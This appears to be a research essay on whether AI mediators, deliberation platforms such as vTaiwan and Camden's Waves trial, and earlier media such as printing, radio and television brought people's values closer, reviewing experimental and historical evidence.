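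The AI had smaller effects on how people saw their opponents. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the AI reported more empathy for the other side (d = 0.15) and a better understanding of its reasons (d = 0.17) than people who had reflected in writing. After the discussion, the small difference in empathy remained, but the difference in understanding was no longer significant. By then, the AI users had no significant advantage on either measure over people who had watched the video. Talking to actual opponents had apparently given the other groups much of the empathy and understanding that the AI users had gained beforehand.

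The clearest improvement in decisions comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. The right answer was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each member saw only some of the ratings, and these pointed each member to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what its members knew. Everyone earned a $1.50 bonus if the whole group chose correctly.

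The AI could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to contribute, or argue for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't given the ratings or told which candidate was best. In some groups each member had a private AI facilitator, and in others everyone shared one.

Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With private facilitators, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same with a shared facilitator. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more of the information about the best candidate that only one member held, an average of 2.3 items compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with AI were more likely to vote unanimously, whether or not they were right.

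The hiring groups talked for at least five minutes and the charity groups for at most five, so a short discussion doesn't by itself prevent an AI from helping. A likelier explanation is that the hiring groups had more room to improve, since two-thirds of them failed without AI. The design of the facilitator may matter too. An earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, as described by Córdova and colleagues, found that AI facilitation led groups to share more information but didn't reliably make their decisions more accurate.

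But we can learn little about value disagreements from the hiring task. The researchers had told everyone what made a candidate the best, so once the members had shared their information, they had nothing left to dispute. Córdova and colleagues say it is an open question whether their facilitator would help where there is no correct answer.

Some evidence suggests that AI mediators also help with conflicts of interest. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a seller in a dispute. Their messages expressed less negative emotion after an AI mediator wrote to them, but this drop did not occur with a human mediator or with no mediator. The AI also increased the two sides' combined gains in disputes that offered trades good for both. So far, AI has helped most when group members lacked information or had missed a deal that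 suited everyone.

### Satisfaction is a poor guide to results

In the second charity study, people significantly preferred having an AI facilitator to having none, although it hadn't increased their agreement. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.22 without AI, 2.39 with the summarising facilitator and 2.14 with the one that looked for problems. Groups with a facilitator also wrote slightly less, 14 messages per round instead of 15.

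Participants' ratings straight after each round don't suggest that AI helped them get more attention when they spoke, an improvement that message counts could miss. On a five-point scale, participants rated how far they had felt heard at 4.5 without AI and 4.4 with either AI facilitator. They rated their satisfaction with the outcome at 4.5 in all three cases. The preference for AI came from their answers about which kind of round they liked best, and Parisi and colleagues suspect that novelty explains some of it.

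The hiring experiment found the opposite mismatch. AI raised the success rate by 24 percentage points, but participants who used it rated their group's discussion no better than those who didn't, on questions including how well it flowed and whether members pooled their information. Participants also liked the shared facilitator more than the private ones, even though both led to the same number of correct decisions.

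People's approval is therefore weak evidence that a mediator works, and developers who train mediators on approval may end up with ones that are pleasant to use but achieve little. A related objection applies to the Habermas Machine, which selects statements it predicts people will endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which reviews criticism of the machine, concludes that endorsement is not a sufficient measure of good deliberation. Participants also need to be able to trace how a system has represented their contributions, and to contest and change it.

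### Values, stakes and lasting change

The four main studies are all some distance from the disputes that deferral would leave to later people:

| Study | Subject of the disagreement | What depended on the result | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | UK social and political questions | No real decision | End of the session |
| Parisi and colleagues | How to divide money among charities | The split of $7,200 in donations | End of the session |
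| Li and colleagues | Three US policies | No real decision | End of the session |
| Córdova and colleagues | Which candidate had the best ratings | A $1.50 bonus for each person | End of the session |

Policy questions mix facts, interests and values, so a change in position doesn't show that anyone's values changed. A person might come to support reducing the prison population only because they read in a group statement that prison does little to prevent crime.

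The charity task comes closest to a dispute about values, because two people can agree on what each charity achieves and still disagree about whether to put orphans or animals first. But the dispute was mild, since the researchers had chosen well-rated charities and few people would think it wrong to fund any of them. An opponent of euthanasia, by contrast, believes the other side wants to permit something seriously wrong. Brexit is a better example of an entrenched conflict, and there the Habermas Machine had no measurable effect.

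The stakes were also low. The $7,200 comes to about $25 per group, and none of it was the participants' own money. People with more to lose would have more reason to exaggerate their positions or withhold information, and these experiments don't show how well the tools would work if they did.

It is also unclear whether the changes lasted. Even in the virtual assembly, which met weekly, the researchers asked for people's positions on a question only immediately before and after they discussed it, because each session covered different questions. The assembly remains the main replication of the Habermas Machine's results, and the machine's own developers ran it.

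A longer follow-up is feasible. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that were still present 14 to 16 days after people had talked one-to-one with a chatbot, though only 47 participants completed that follow-up. The result may not carry over to groups, because someone who has moved towards the views of four strangers during an hour online goes back to friends and family who may still hold the old view. Researchers would need to question the group's members again after that to find out whether the agreement had lasted.

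## What happened when governments and companies used these tools?

In most of the experiments, nobody had to act on what the groups agreed. Governments have since used some of the same tools on real policies. In the best-known case, an online process in Taiwan produced terms for legalising Uber. In a more recent case, residents of the London borough of Camden discussed social care. People in both places agreed on a good deal, but human organisers did much of the work, officials didn't have to follow the results, and most of the agreement concerned interests and public services rather than values.

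### vTaiwan and the Uber dispute

In spring 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. That December a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to an event run by g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a network of programmers and activists, and asked for volunteers to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. They built vTaiwan. Al Nakhl, Scully and justintseng (2021), in *vTaiwan*, describe its four stages:

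1. Someone proposes an issue at a weekly meeting. It goes ahead only if both the relevant part of the government and the vTaiwan volunteers take it up.
2. For about a month, organisers publish background material, ministries answer questions, and people vote on each other's statements in Polis.
3. Officials, experts and the groups most affected discuss the results at a meeting that the public can watch and question online.
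4. Organisers turn any "rough consensus" into a guideline or a draft law. The government must accept it or explain why it won't.

Polis therefore does only part of the work, and people still have to negotiate in person.

When vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber in 2015, the company had been operating in Taiwan for two years and taxi drivers opposed it. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants, who wrote 196 comments and cast 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes each. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives a figure of 3,000 participants, and g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018) gives more than 4,000, perhaps because these counts include people who opened the survey without voting.

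Polis divided the voters into two groups, roughly for and against Uber. Moats and Tseng argue that this made the public look more divided than it was. On the map of votes, people formed one long spread with a pole at each end, not two separate clusters. Their comments also suggested more nuanced positions than their votes could show. If participants read such a map as showing who is on their side, they could also learn from it which camp they belong to, even though the tool is meant to find common ground.

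The survey's points of agreement set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August 2015, which 1,875 people attended, according to Shareable. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. A taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on terms acceptable to both. The largest taxi company offered to improve its service if it could charge prices that varied with demand.

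Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped moderate the meeting, said in an interview on archive.tw (2016) that cabinet members made the final decisions, using the results of the earlier stages. In May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow, and high-end services could operate through apps as long as they did not charge less than existing taxis.

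The dispute with Uber continued after the agreement, though many accounts of vTaiwan end there and present Uber as its greatest success. PDIS's *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, on a Taiwanese government site, credits the process with helping to break the impasse. Tang said in a later talk that the agreed terms had required companies to pay taxes, display their registration and provide proof of insurance, and that UberX, the service at the centre of the dispute, had not yet met them. Fortune (2016) reported that by December 2016 the authorities had fined Uber NT$66 million for 465 violations. The cabinet planned to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, the highest in the world for ride-sharing, and Uber complained that nobody had consulted it.

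The complaint returned in 2019, when the transport ministry passed another rule and Uber (2019) accused it of ignoring 7,000 public comments. Uber was defending its own business, so its account should be read with some caution, but the new rule shows that the 2015 agreement had not settled how Taiwan would regulate the company. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed drivers who had worked through three phases of regulation. The drivers felt that the rules made their work legitimate, but the rules also restricted their access to the platforms and changed the nature of the job.

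Tang concluded that vTaiwan's process didn't work for Uber, a multinational company already operating illegally in many countries. vTaiwan drew its authority from getting every domestic party with a stake in an issue to take part, so that neither the media nor parliament could dismiss the result. Uber came to the meeting and made promises, but it could break them, pay the fines and keep operating.

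The dispute was mainly about interests: drivers' incomes, passengers' safety, and a company's wish to avoid the costs its competitors paid. People may also have disagreed about how far a government should protect livelihoods from competition, which is a question of values. But they could support compulsory insurance whatever their answer, so the agreement didn't need to resolve that question.

### Whether anyone had to listen

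By February 2018 vTaiwan had discussed 26 issues, and 80% of them had led to "some decisive government action", according to g0v's page. Al Nakhl and colleagues make the stronger claim that the government had carried out more than 80% of vTaiwan's *proposals*. But a government can act decisively on an issue without doing what the participants proposed, as Taiwan's did when it increased Uber's fines.

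Some retellings also overstate participation. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, writes that over 200,000 people helped craft 26 pieces of national legislation. Al Nakhl and colleagues report that the mailing list had 200,000 people and that individual discussions drew 350 to 2,300. The 26 laws appear to be the 26 issues that g0v counted, not all of which led to action.

vTaiwan still had some real successes. In 2016, according to PDIS, hundreds of people used it to work out rules for selling alcohol online within a few weeks, after years of talks between businesses and social groups had broken down. That is the closest thing in vTaiwan's record to the before-and-after comparison that supporters of deferral need. PDIS was promoting the process, though, and the second attempt differed from the first in more than its software. Ordinary citizens joined in, and vTaiwan's neutral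 volunteers ran the discussion.

vTaiwan's influence then faded. Noveck quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create it, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. He said legislators didn't take it seriously because its recommendations weren't binding. Noveck compares it with Decide Madrid, a website where residents of Madrid could propose policies. Nearly half a million people signed up and submitted 28,000 proposals, and one became policy.

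Democracy Technologies is more positive about vTaiwan, citing its effect on rules for e-scooters and financial technology, but it also quotes a policymaker who called the process "a tiger without teeth". The government runs a newer platform, Join, which also uses Polis and covers a wider range of subjects, including drunk driving and sexual assault. Polis remained in use after vTaiwan lost influence, so a shortage of good tools doesn't explain the decline.

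### Waves in Camden

Ten years after the Uber survey, a British trial set out to use newer tools. Camden Council (2025) launched it as the country's "largest ever trial in participatory democracy", and promised to use AI to let thousands of residents shape decisions about adult social care. The think tank Demos ran the programme, called Waves, with money from Google's charitable arm. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes the four phases:

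- More than 1,200 residents answered an online question about what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. Their answers formed ten themes.
- An outside organisation randomly selected 50 people from nearly 800 who had volunteered for more, aiming for a panel that resembled the borough. Of these, 41 took part in three online sessions, where they heard from experts, ranked the themes and suggested actions.
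- More than 550 residents commented on a summary of the results.
- Thirty of the 41 came back to write a list of what they expected from individuals, communities, care workers, the council and the national government.

The council spent £31,500 on delivery, not counting staff time. Panel members received the London Living Wage. Most of the residents in the first phase had never taken part in a council decision.

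Waves used three main tools, and none worked as its designers had hoped:

| Tool | Intended use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Remesh | Collect residents' answers and predict which ones others would agree with | Residents used it, but the council set aside the predictions because of unresolved technical queries |
| PSi | Run small audio discussions and votes with fewer human facilitators | Facilitators still had to step in, and the council judged it unfit for the purpose |
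| KnowMore | Answer questions from a fixed collection of trusted documents, using generative AI | Very few people used it |

PSi performed worst when it had the most suggestions to process. The panel had produced 142 suggestions, which staff condensed to 71. To fit them all in, the software cut each discussion to ten minutes and gave each person only some of the ideas to consider. It then eliminated the least popular ideas after each round. The council had more confidence in the panel's ranking of the ten themes, because more members had discussed each theme. Staff also had to check PSi's AI analysis by hand.

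Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* found that some groups without a facilitator sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had been able to share their views in these discussions, but Demos was still undecided about whether groups need human facilitators. The council went back to Zoom and its ordinary polling feature for the last phase.

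AI therefore contributed little to the panel's final agreement. Camden is better evidence of what a paid panel can do online with expert speakers and trained facilitators.

The panel had decided that 73% support would count as consensus, and each of the five sets of expectations got between 83% and 97%, or 25 to 29 people if all 30 members voted. But some of the expectations would be hard to oppose, such as that people should treat each other with respect and kindness.

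Earlier discussions had raised harder questions. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) quotes a resident who asked how much the government should pay for care and whether anyone should have to sell their house to get it. This is partly a factual question about costs and taxes and partly a value disagreement about what people owe to strangers and what they may keep for their children. The final list includes the heading "Fair & Sustainable Funding". Someone who wants the state to pay for everyone and someone who wants homeowners to pay for themselves could both vote for that.

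In the final survey, 83% of panel members said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. They had spent many hours learning about a system that most of the public knows little about, so their views may have changed because they learned new facts rather than because they adopted new values.

The results were not binding, and officials' July 2026 report asked Camden's cabinet only to note the findings. The council was already doing most of what residents had suggested, which officials took as a sign that it needed to communicate better. The findings will feed into a new strategy that the council expects to approve in 2027, and it has promised to tell participants what it has done with their ideas. It still prefers to consult people at least partly in person.

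### Public input into how AI behaves

AI companies already face the question of whose values their models should follow, which is closer to the question that deferral would postpone. In 2023, a project called Collective Constitutional AI used Polis to put a version of this question to the public. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang says that around 1,000 Americans, chosen to be statistically representative, took part. The AI company Anthropic then used the statements that best bridged the different groups as a constitution, a set of written principles for training a model.

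This gives the public more direct influence over the outcome than Camden's panel had, because a company can train a model on the principles people choose. But selecting statements with support across groups also removes the ones that divide them. Suppose both groups agree that an AI should be honest, but disagree about whether it should help a terminally ill user find out about euthanasia abroad. The constitution would include the honesty principle but nothing about euthanasia. The model will still respond when a user asks, and its response will depend on other principles, other training data or the developer's choices. A constitution built this way therefore leaves the company to decide the questions on which people's values conflict most.

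The participants were also all from one country. A statement supported across American opinion groups may divide people elsewhere, and a method that keeps only the statements every group supports would probably keep fewer if it included people from more countries.

### From taxis to deeper conflicts

These cases aren't a representative sample of disputes. vTaiwan could take up an issue only if the government was willing, and the government used it mostly for issues in the digital economy. Camden chose its subject partly because almost everyone may need care one day. Governments have less reason to hand over a dispute if they expect it to stay deadlocked or already know what they want. A high success rate on the issues they handed over is therefore weak evidence of how the tools would do on other issues.

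The agreement also benefited each group without requiring anyone to accept something they thought seriously wrong. Passengers got insurance, taxi drivers got competitors who had to register, and Uber got a legal way to operate. Value conflicts often lack terms like these. In the euthanasia dispute, more money for palliative care would be such a term, but it would not settle whether a doctor may end a patient's life.

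The failures may be more likely than the successes to recur when people try to agree on values. Uber and the Taiwanese government disagreed about licences, tax and insurance. Their agreement didn't hold, even though compliance was fairly easy to check and the state had the power to punish Uber. A settlement about the long-run future would need to bind parties with far more at stake, possibly with no authority above them.

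Supporters of the tools can reply that this evidence comes from early versions. The Uber process used no language model, and later AI could easily surpass the immature products Camden used. That is a reasonable response to the silent discussion groups and the rushed ranking of 71 ideas, but it doesn't address Hsu's complaint, because legislators can ignore a summary of public opinion just as easily when it is excellent.

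## Did earlier communication technologies bring people's values closer?

The trials in Taiwan and Camden were too short to show whether a tool changes what a society values. Printing, radio, television and social media have been in use for longer. Each made it far easier to reach other people, but for the most part that was not enough to produce agreement. People who received the same message often grew more alike, but different groups received different messages, and some of those messages set the groups against each other.

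The effects of a communication technology are hard to isolate. A city that acquired a printing press early was probably richer and more literate than its neighbours, and might have changed its religion without one. The best studies use something that affected people's access to the technology but should have had no other effect on their opinions, such as a hill that blocked a radio signal.

### Printing and the Reformation

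Johann Gutenberg invented Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz in about 1450. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) reports that by 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books. The Catholic Church was one of their biggest early customers. But after Martin Luther began attacking its doctrines and abuses in 1517, his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies in about three years.

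Historians have long argued over whether printing caused the Reformation or merely accompanied it. To test this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, so this distance helps predict whether a city had a press by 1500. He assumed that distance did not directly affect whether a city became Protestant, and used it to separate the effect of the press from that of wealth, literacy and other local advantages.

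By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530. The effect fell to 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 by 1600, which Rubin attributes to politics and to the further spread of printing. The published version of the paper, Rubin (2014), gives a minimum of 29 points for 1600. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because cities near Mainz were also more likely to be German-speaking, and Luther reached most of his readers in German. The method depends on control variables to account for such advantages.

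A press could serve either side, so what printers chose to print also matters. Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*, collected data on the output of European printers from 1454 to 1600 and found that competition between a city's printers predicted the content of their books. Cities that printed more Protestant material were also more likely to change their institutions. As a check, they used the deaths of printers, which changed competition in a city for reasons unrelated to its religious leanings. In Germany, Luther's supporters dominated the press in his early years as a public figure, but Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, warn against assuming the same was true elsewhere.

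Most residents of a converted city ended up in the same new church, but Europe as a whole went from one dominant western church to several. Reformers such as Luther and the Swiss preacher Huldrych Zwingli never settled some of their disagreements about doctrine. A city's conversion is also an imperfect measure of its residents' values, because some city councillors supported the Reformation in order to confiscate Church property.

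### Radio in Germany

German radio carried mostly cultural and educational programmes until 1929. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, then added political news slanted in its favour and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. On 30 January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and gained control of broadcasting, which gave the Nazis five weeks of radio propaganda before the election in March.

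The same transmitters therefore carried opposite messages within a few years. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated the strength of the signal in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They then compared how the vote changed in places with and without reception:

| Election | Who controlled political radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
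|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The March election was only partly free, because the Nazis had arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democrats' meetings. But they did this both in places with radio and in places without it, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two.

Under the Nazi dictatorship, the same radio propaganda was sent to all of Germany, but it increased the differences in antisemitic behavior between regions. Overall, it led more Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues identified partly from pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In places with little such history, the broadcasts reduced both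 the letters and the deportations that followed denunciations.

Adena and colleagues conclude that at least some of the propaganda's effect came from persuading listeners or putting them off. The backlash supports this. If the propaganda had only signalled to existing antisemites that nobody would punish them, it might have had no effect in more tolerant places, but it wouldn't have made people there less likely to denounce their neighbours.

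### Radio in Rwanda, before and after the genocide

Hutu extremists founded the Rwandan radio station RTLM in 1993. Its broadcasters called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide, in which soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people.

Hills blocked the signal of RTLM, a radio station that incited genocide in Rwanda, in some villages but not in others. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared each village's reception with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence there. The total was about 509,000, and he attributes about 51,000 (10%) of these cases to RTLM. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. Much of RTLM's influence seems to have spread by word of mouth. He estimates that it drew 6,000 people into militia violence in villages that could hear it,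 and another 16,000 through its effects on neighbouring villages.

Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that reception is a poor measure of listening. In the 1991 census, 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, yet the reception data imply that only about 20% of the population could receive RTLM. Rwandans also listened in bars, at markets and at work. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

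Danning also checked whether reception helps predict the violence. Given two villages chosen at random, Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without it. Danning accepts that RTLM probably had some effect, and a cause of one-tenth of the violence might barely improve such predictions. But the estimate of 51,000 is less secure than it looks, especially as interviews with perpetrators suggest that local people recruited most of them face to face.

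Even if the estimate is right, it measures violence rather than values. RTLM's broadcasters made it clear that the new government would not punish killers and that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. People could have joined in out of fear or to loot their neighbours' property, without changing their view of what was right.

After the genocide, a new government used the state station, Radio Rwanda, to promote a shared national identity in place of ethnic ones. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) also used the hills to compare villages with and without reception, testing 438 people in 52 villages. In one task, people chose five partners from a pool of 15 for a joint activity. Those in villages with reception were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other ethnic group. In another task, people decided how much money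 to entrust to someone else. When they decided in private, offers across ethnic lines were 47% higher in villages with reception, while offers within each group were about the same with or without it.

Rwandans who seem to harbour ethnic prejudice risk arrest, and the ruling party has informants in the villages, so people might have made high offers only to appear unprejudiced. To test this, Blouin and Mukand had some people make their offers in public. In villages without reception, public offers were over 25% higher than private ones, as one would expect if people were trying to hide prejudice, but in villages with reception the two were similar. This suggests that the broadcasts had changed how people privately felt about the other group.

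This is good evidence that a mass medium can bring hostile groups closer. But Blouin and Mukand measured trust, which can grow between people who still disagree about justice or religion. The government also controlled the media and made it illegal to mention ethnicity in public debate, so we can't tell from the study whether the same broadcasts would have worked if critics had been free to answer them.

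### Television in India and Brazil

Television can change attitudes even when its programmes aren't designed to. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) used a three-year survey in India, during which 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time, and compared changes in these villages with changes elsewhere. Within a year of cable's arrival, women became less likely to say that a husband beating his wife was acceptable, less likely to prefer that their next child be a boy, and more likely to report a say in household decisions.

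Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results with the original data and code, but found that several were fragile. The result on domestic violence combined six questions but depended heavily on one of them. Jensen and Oster had described that question as asking whether a man may beat his wife if her family doesn't provide the expected jewellery, but the interviewers had actually asked about a wife who misused household money or spent it on herself. Without this question, the effect shrank and was only marginally significant. It disappeared when Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation. The results on autonomy were more robust, at least by Jensen and Oster's own measure.

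The replication also found that cable had no effect on women with no education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. If that is right, television may have brought educated village women's values closer to those of the people they saw on screen and further from those of their neighbours. The survey also relied on what women told an interviewer, and some may have learned from television which answers an educated stranger would approve of.

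*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012), a study from Brazil, avoids this last problem because it measures births. It examined the spread of the Globo network, whose soap operas drew huge audiences. In the 115 soap operas analysed, 72% of the main female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had only one, when real Brazilian families were much larger. As Globo's signal reached new areas at different times, the chance of a woman there giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. The effect was strongest among poorer women, who had more children to begin with, so television probably narrowed a difference between social groups. The writers of the soap operas seem to have shown small families without arguing for them, and viewers didn't have to side with anyone against their neighbours.

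Women can have fewer children without changing their values, though. Some may always have wanted a small family and only learned from television that other people would find it normal.

### Social media

Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political side, as distinct from disagreement with its policies. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024) compared surveys from twelve rich democracies over four decades. Polarization rose in six countries, most of all in the United States, and fell in the other six. The internet, which people often blame for polarization, spread in all twelve, so it can't be enough on its own to make people dislike their opponents. It also did not prevent that dislike from growing in half of the countries.

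Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers run experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from like-minded sources in people's feeds by about a third for three months. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced Meta's ranking with a chronological feed. Neither change had a measurable effect on affective polarization. Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote, which also had little effect on how they felt about the other party.

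These results are evidence against the idea that a person's feed quickly makes them hostile, and equally against the idea that seeing more of the other side makes them friendly. They can't rule out slower effects, or effects on society as a whole. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it and hears from politicians and journalists who have adapted to it.

Later experiments changed the tone of the feed instead of its political balance. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, the extension moved these posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. People who saw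 fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The change was small, but the extension only reordered posts that were already in people's feeds.

A social media feed can change people's opinions without changing how warmly they feel towards their opponents. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned X users in the United States to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people's opinions on some issues more conservative but had no significant effect on affective polarization. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not move opinions in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that people had followed accounts the algorithm showed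 them and kept seeing those accounts after the switch.

### Have national values converged?

If new media were making the world's values more alike, long-running surveys should show it. Since 1981, researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people in dozens of countries similar questions, including whether divorce, homosexuality or euthanasia can ever be justified. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found that economic development tended to move countries towards tolerance and away from traditional authority. But the values of countries with different religious histories stayed distinct even as those countries grew richer.

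Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the survey's data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values had moved further apart, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more alike. These trends coincided with the spread of satellite television, the internet and social media, so global communication was compatible with both.

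These figures don't show what caused the divergence. Without television and the internet, the countries might have moved even further apart. National averages also don't measure disagreement within a country. And countries can drift apart for a while even when all of them are moving in the same direction, if some move faster, so someone who expects eventual convergence could argue that the West has changed first. But the gap grew over forty years, which is about as long as some people propose to wait before deciding which values should guide AI.

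### What decided the direction

In the radio cases, who controlled the broadcasts mattered most. Germany had the same transmitters in 1930 and 1933, but radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed when the Nazis took them over. In Rwanda, extremists used radio to help mobilise killers, and a later government used it to build trust between the same two ethnic groups. No single authority controlled the early printing presses, which made it easier for a dissenting movement to reach the public and harder for anyone to restore agreement afterwards.

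A shared channel is also not enough to bring people's values closer. Brazilian women of all classes could watch the same soap operas without feeling that anyone was attacking them. In Croatia, by contrast, people in some villages could pick up Serbian radio, and a 2014 study by DellaVigna and colleagues, cited by Danning and by Blouin and Mukand, found that those with better reception gave more support to extreme nationalist parties. The broadcasts made them more hostile, presumably because the broadcasters were speaking to Serbs and had no reason to consider how they sounded to Croats. The backlash against Nazi propaganda in tolerant parts of Germany fits the same pattern, since in both cases listeners judged the message by the views they already held.

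The third influence was what the medium rewarded. Early printers had to sell books, and Luther's sold well. Globo's producers needed a national audience, so they had a reason to avoid alienating half of it. Social media companies earn money from attention, and hostile posts attract it. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment suggests that social media's effect on users depends on how companies choose to rank posts and isn't fixed by the medium, since the same users on the same platform felt differently about their opponents after the posts were reordered.

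### How far the comparison extends to AI mediators

An AI mediator also has an owner, and its effect depends on what the owner sets it to optimise. The earlier comparison of the Schulze rule and the veto core showed how much this choice can matter even when nobody intends harm. An owner who does intend harm would have more ways to cause it than a radio announcer.

The pattern of local convergence and wider divergence could also recur. If each country, church or political movement used its own mediator, trained on its members' opinions, each group might become more united, as the residents of a Protestant city did, while the groups drifted apart. In experiments with the Habermas Machine, researchers randomly assigned people to mixed groups. Outside experiments, people would choose whom to talk to, and a mediator can't help people who haven't agreed to talk to each other.

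In other ways the comparison underrates AI. Radio and television carry messages from a few people to many, as early printers mostly did. None of those media were designed to find terms that opponents could accept. An AI mediator starts with the parties' own views, and they can criticise or reject its draft, which Croatian villagers could not do with a Serbian broadcast. It can also phrase the same proposal differently for each listener. That might avoid the kind of backlash that Nazi propaganda provoked, though the same ability would also make an AI better at persuading people of almost anything.

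History is therefore a poor guide to whether a mediator can help a particular group. It is more useful for predicting what happens if most people encounter AI mainly through private conversations with a few companies' chatbots. That would resemble broadcasting more than mediation, because a few developers would shape what a very large audience heard, even if each person heard it in different words.

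The history also suggests that easier communication may help people make bargains more than it brings their values closer. Printing divided Europeans over religion, but it also helped them trade, and Catholic and Protestant merchants could use the same price lists. Dittmar and Seabold found that cities whose printers produced more business education manuals grew faster, and Rubin cites evidence that printed news-sheets with financial information helped integrate distant markets.

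## Would more reflection with AI help lead people to the same values?

Printing, radio and television changed people's values mainly by bringing them other people's messages. AI could also help people think through the values they already hold. This would probably resolve some disagreements, because they rest on mistakes. But people who start from different views may still disagree after careful thought. In weekend discussions without AI, participants moved closer for a while or came to see a dispute in the same terms, but they did not settle on the same values.

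### The case for convergence

AI could correct many of the errors of fact and reasoning behind moral disputes. For example, a man might oppose euthanasia because he thinks doctors should never do anything that shortens a life, but support a patient's right to have a ventilator switched off. If an AI asked him about the conflict, he might change his mind about one case or find a principle that separates them. If most moral disagreement comes from errors like these, correcting them would bring people much closer to agreement.

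Moral reasoning may also be too hard for people to do well unaided. Forethought's essay on convergence quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares the most celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs because they are barely able to do philosophy at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. Each person could then have it simulate billions of long reflections from different starting points and see where they led.

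Optimists can also point out that over the last few centuries most societies have come to reject slavery and give women more rights, perhaps through education and argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this trend will continue by itself. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. Liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, an advantage they could lose once human labour has no economic value. Past movements also relied on victims speaking for themselves, but chickens can't speak, and a company could design a digital mind never to complain.

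### Why people might reflect and still disagree

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that much of this agreement is about means. Suppose one person thinks only pleasant experiences make a life go well, and another thinks a life goes well when the person living it gets what they want. Both would support curing malaria, because illness is unpleasant and gets in the way of almost any plan. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a life of constant bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might see little value in that.

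Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pushed the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it, but their values began to change because of government pressure rather than reflection.

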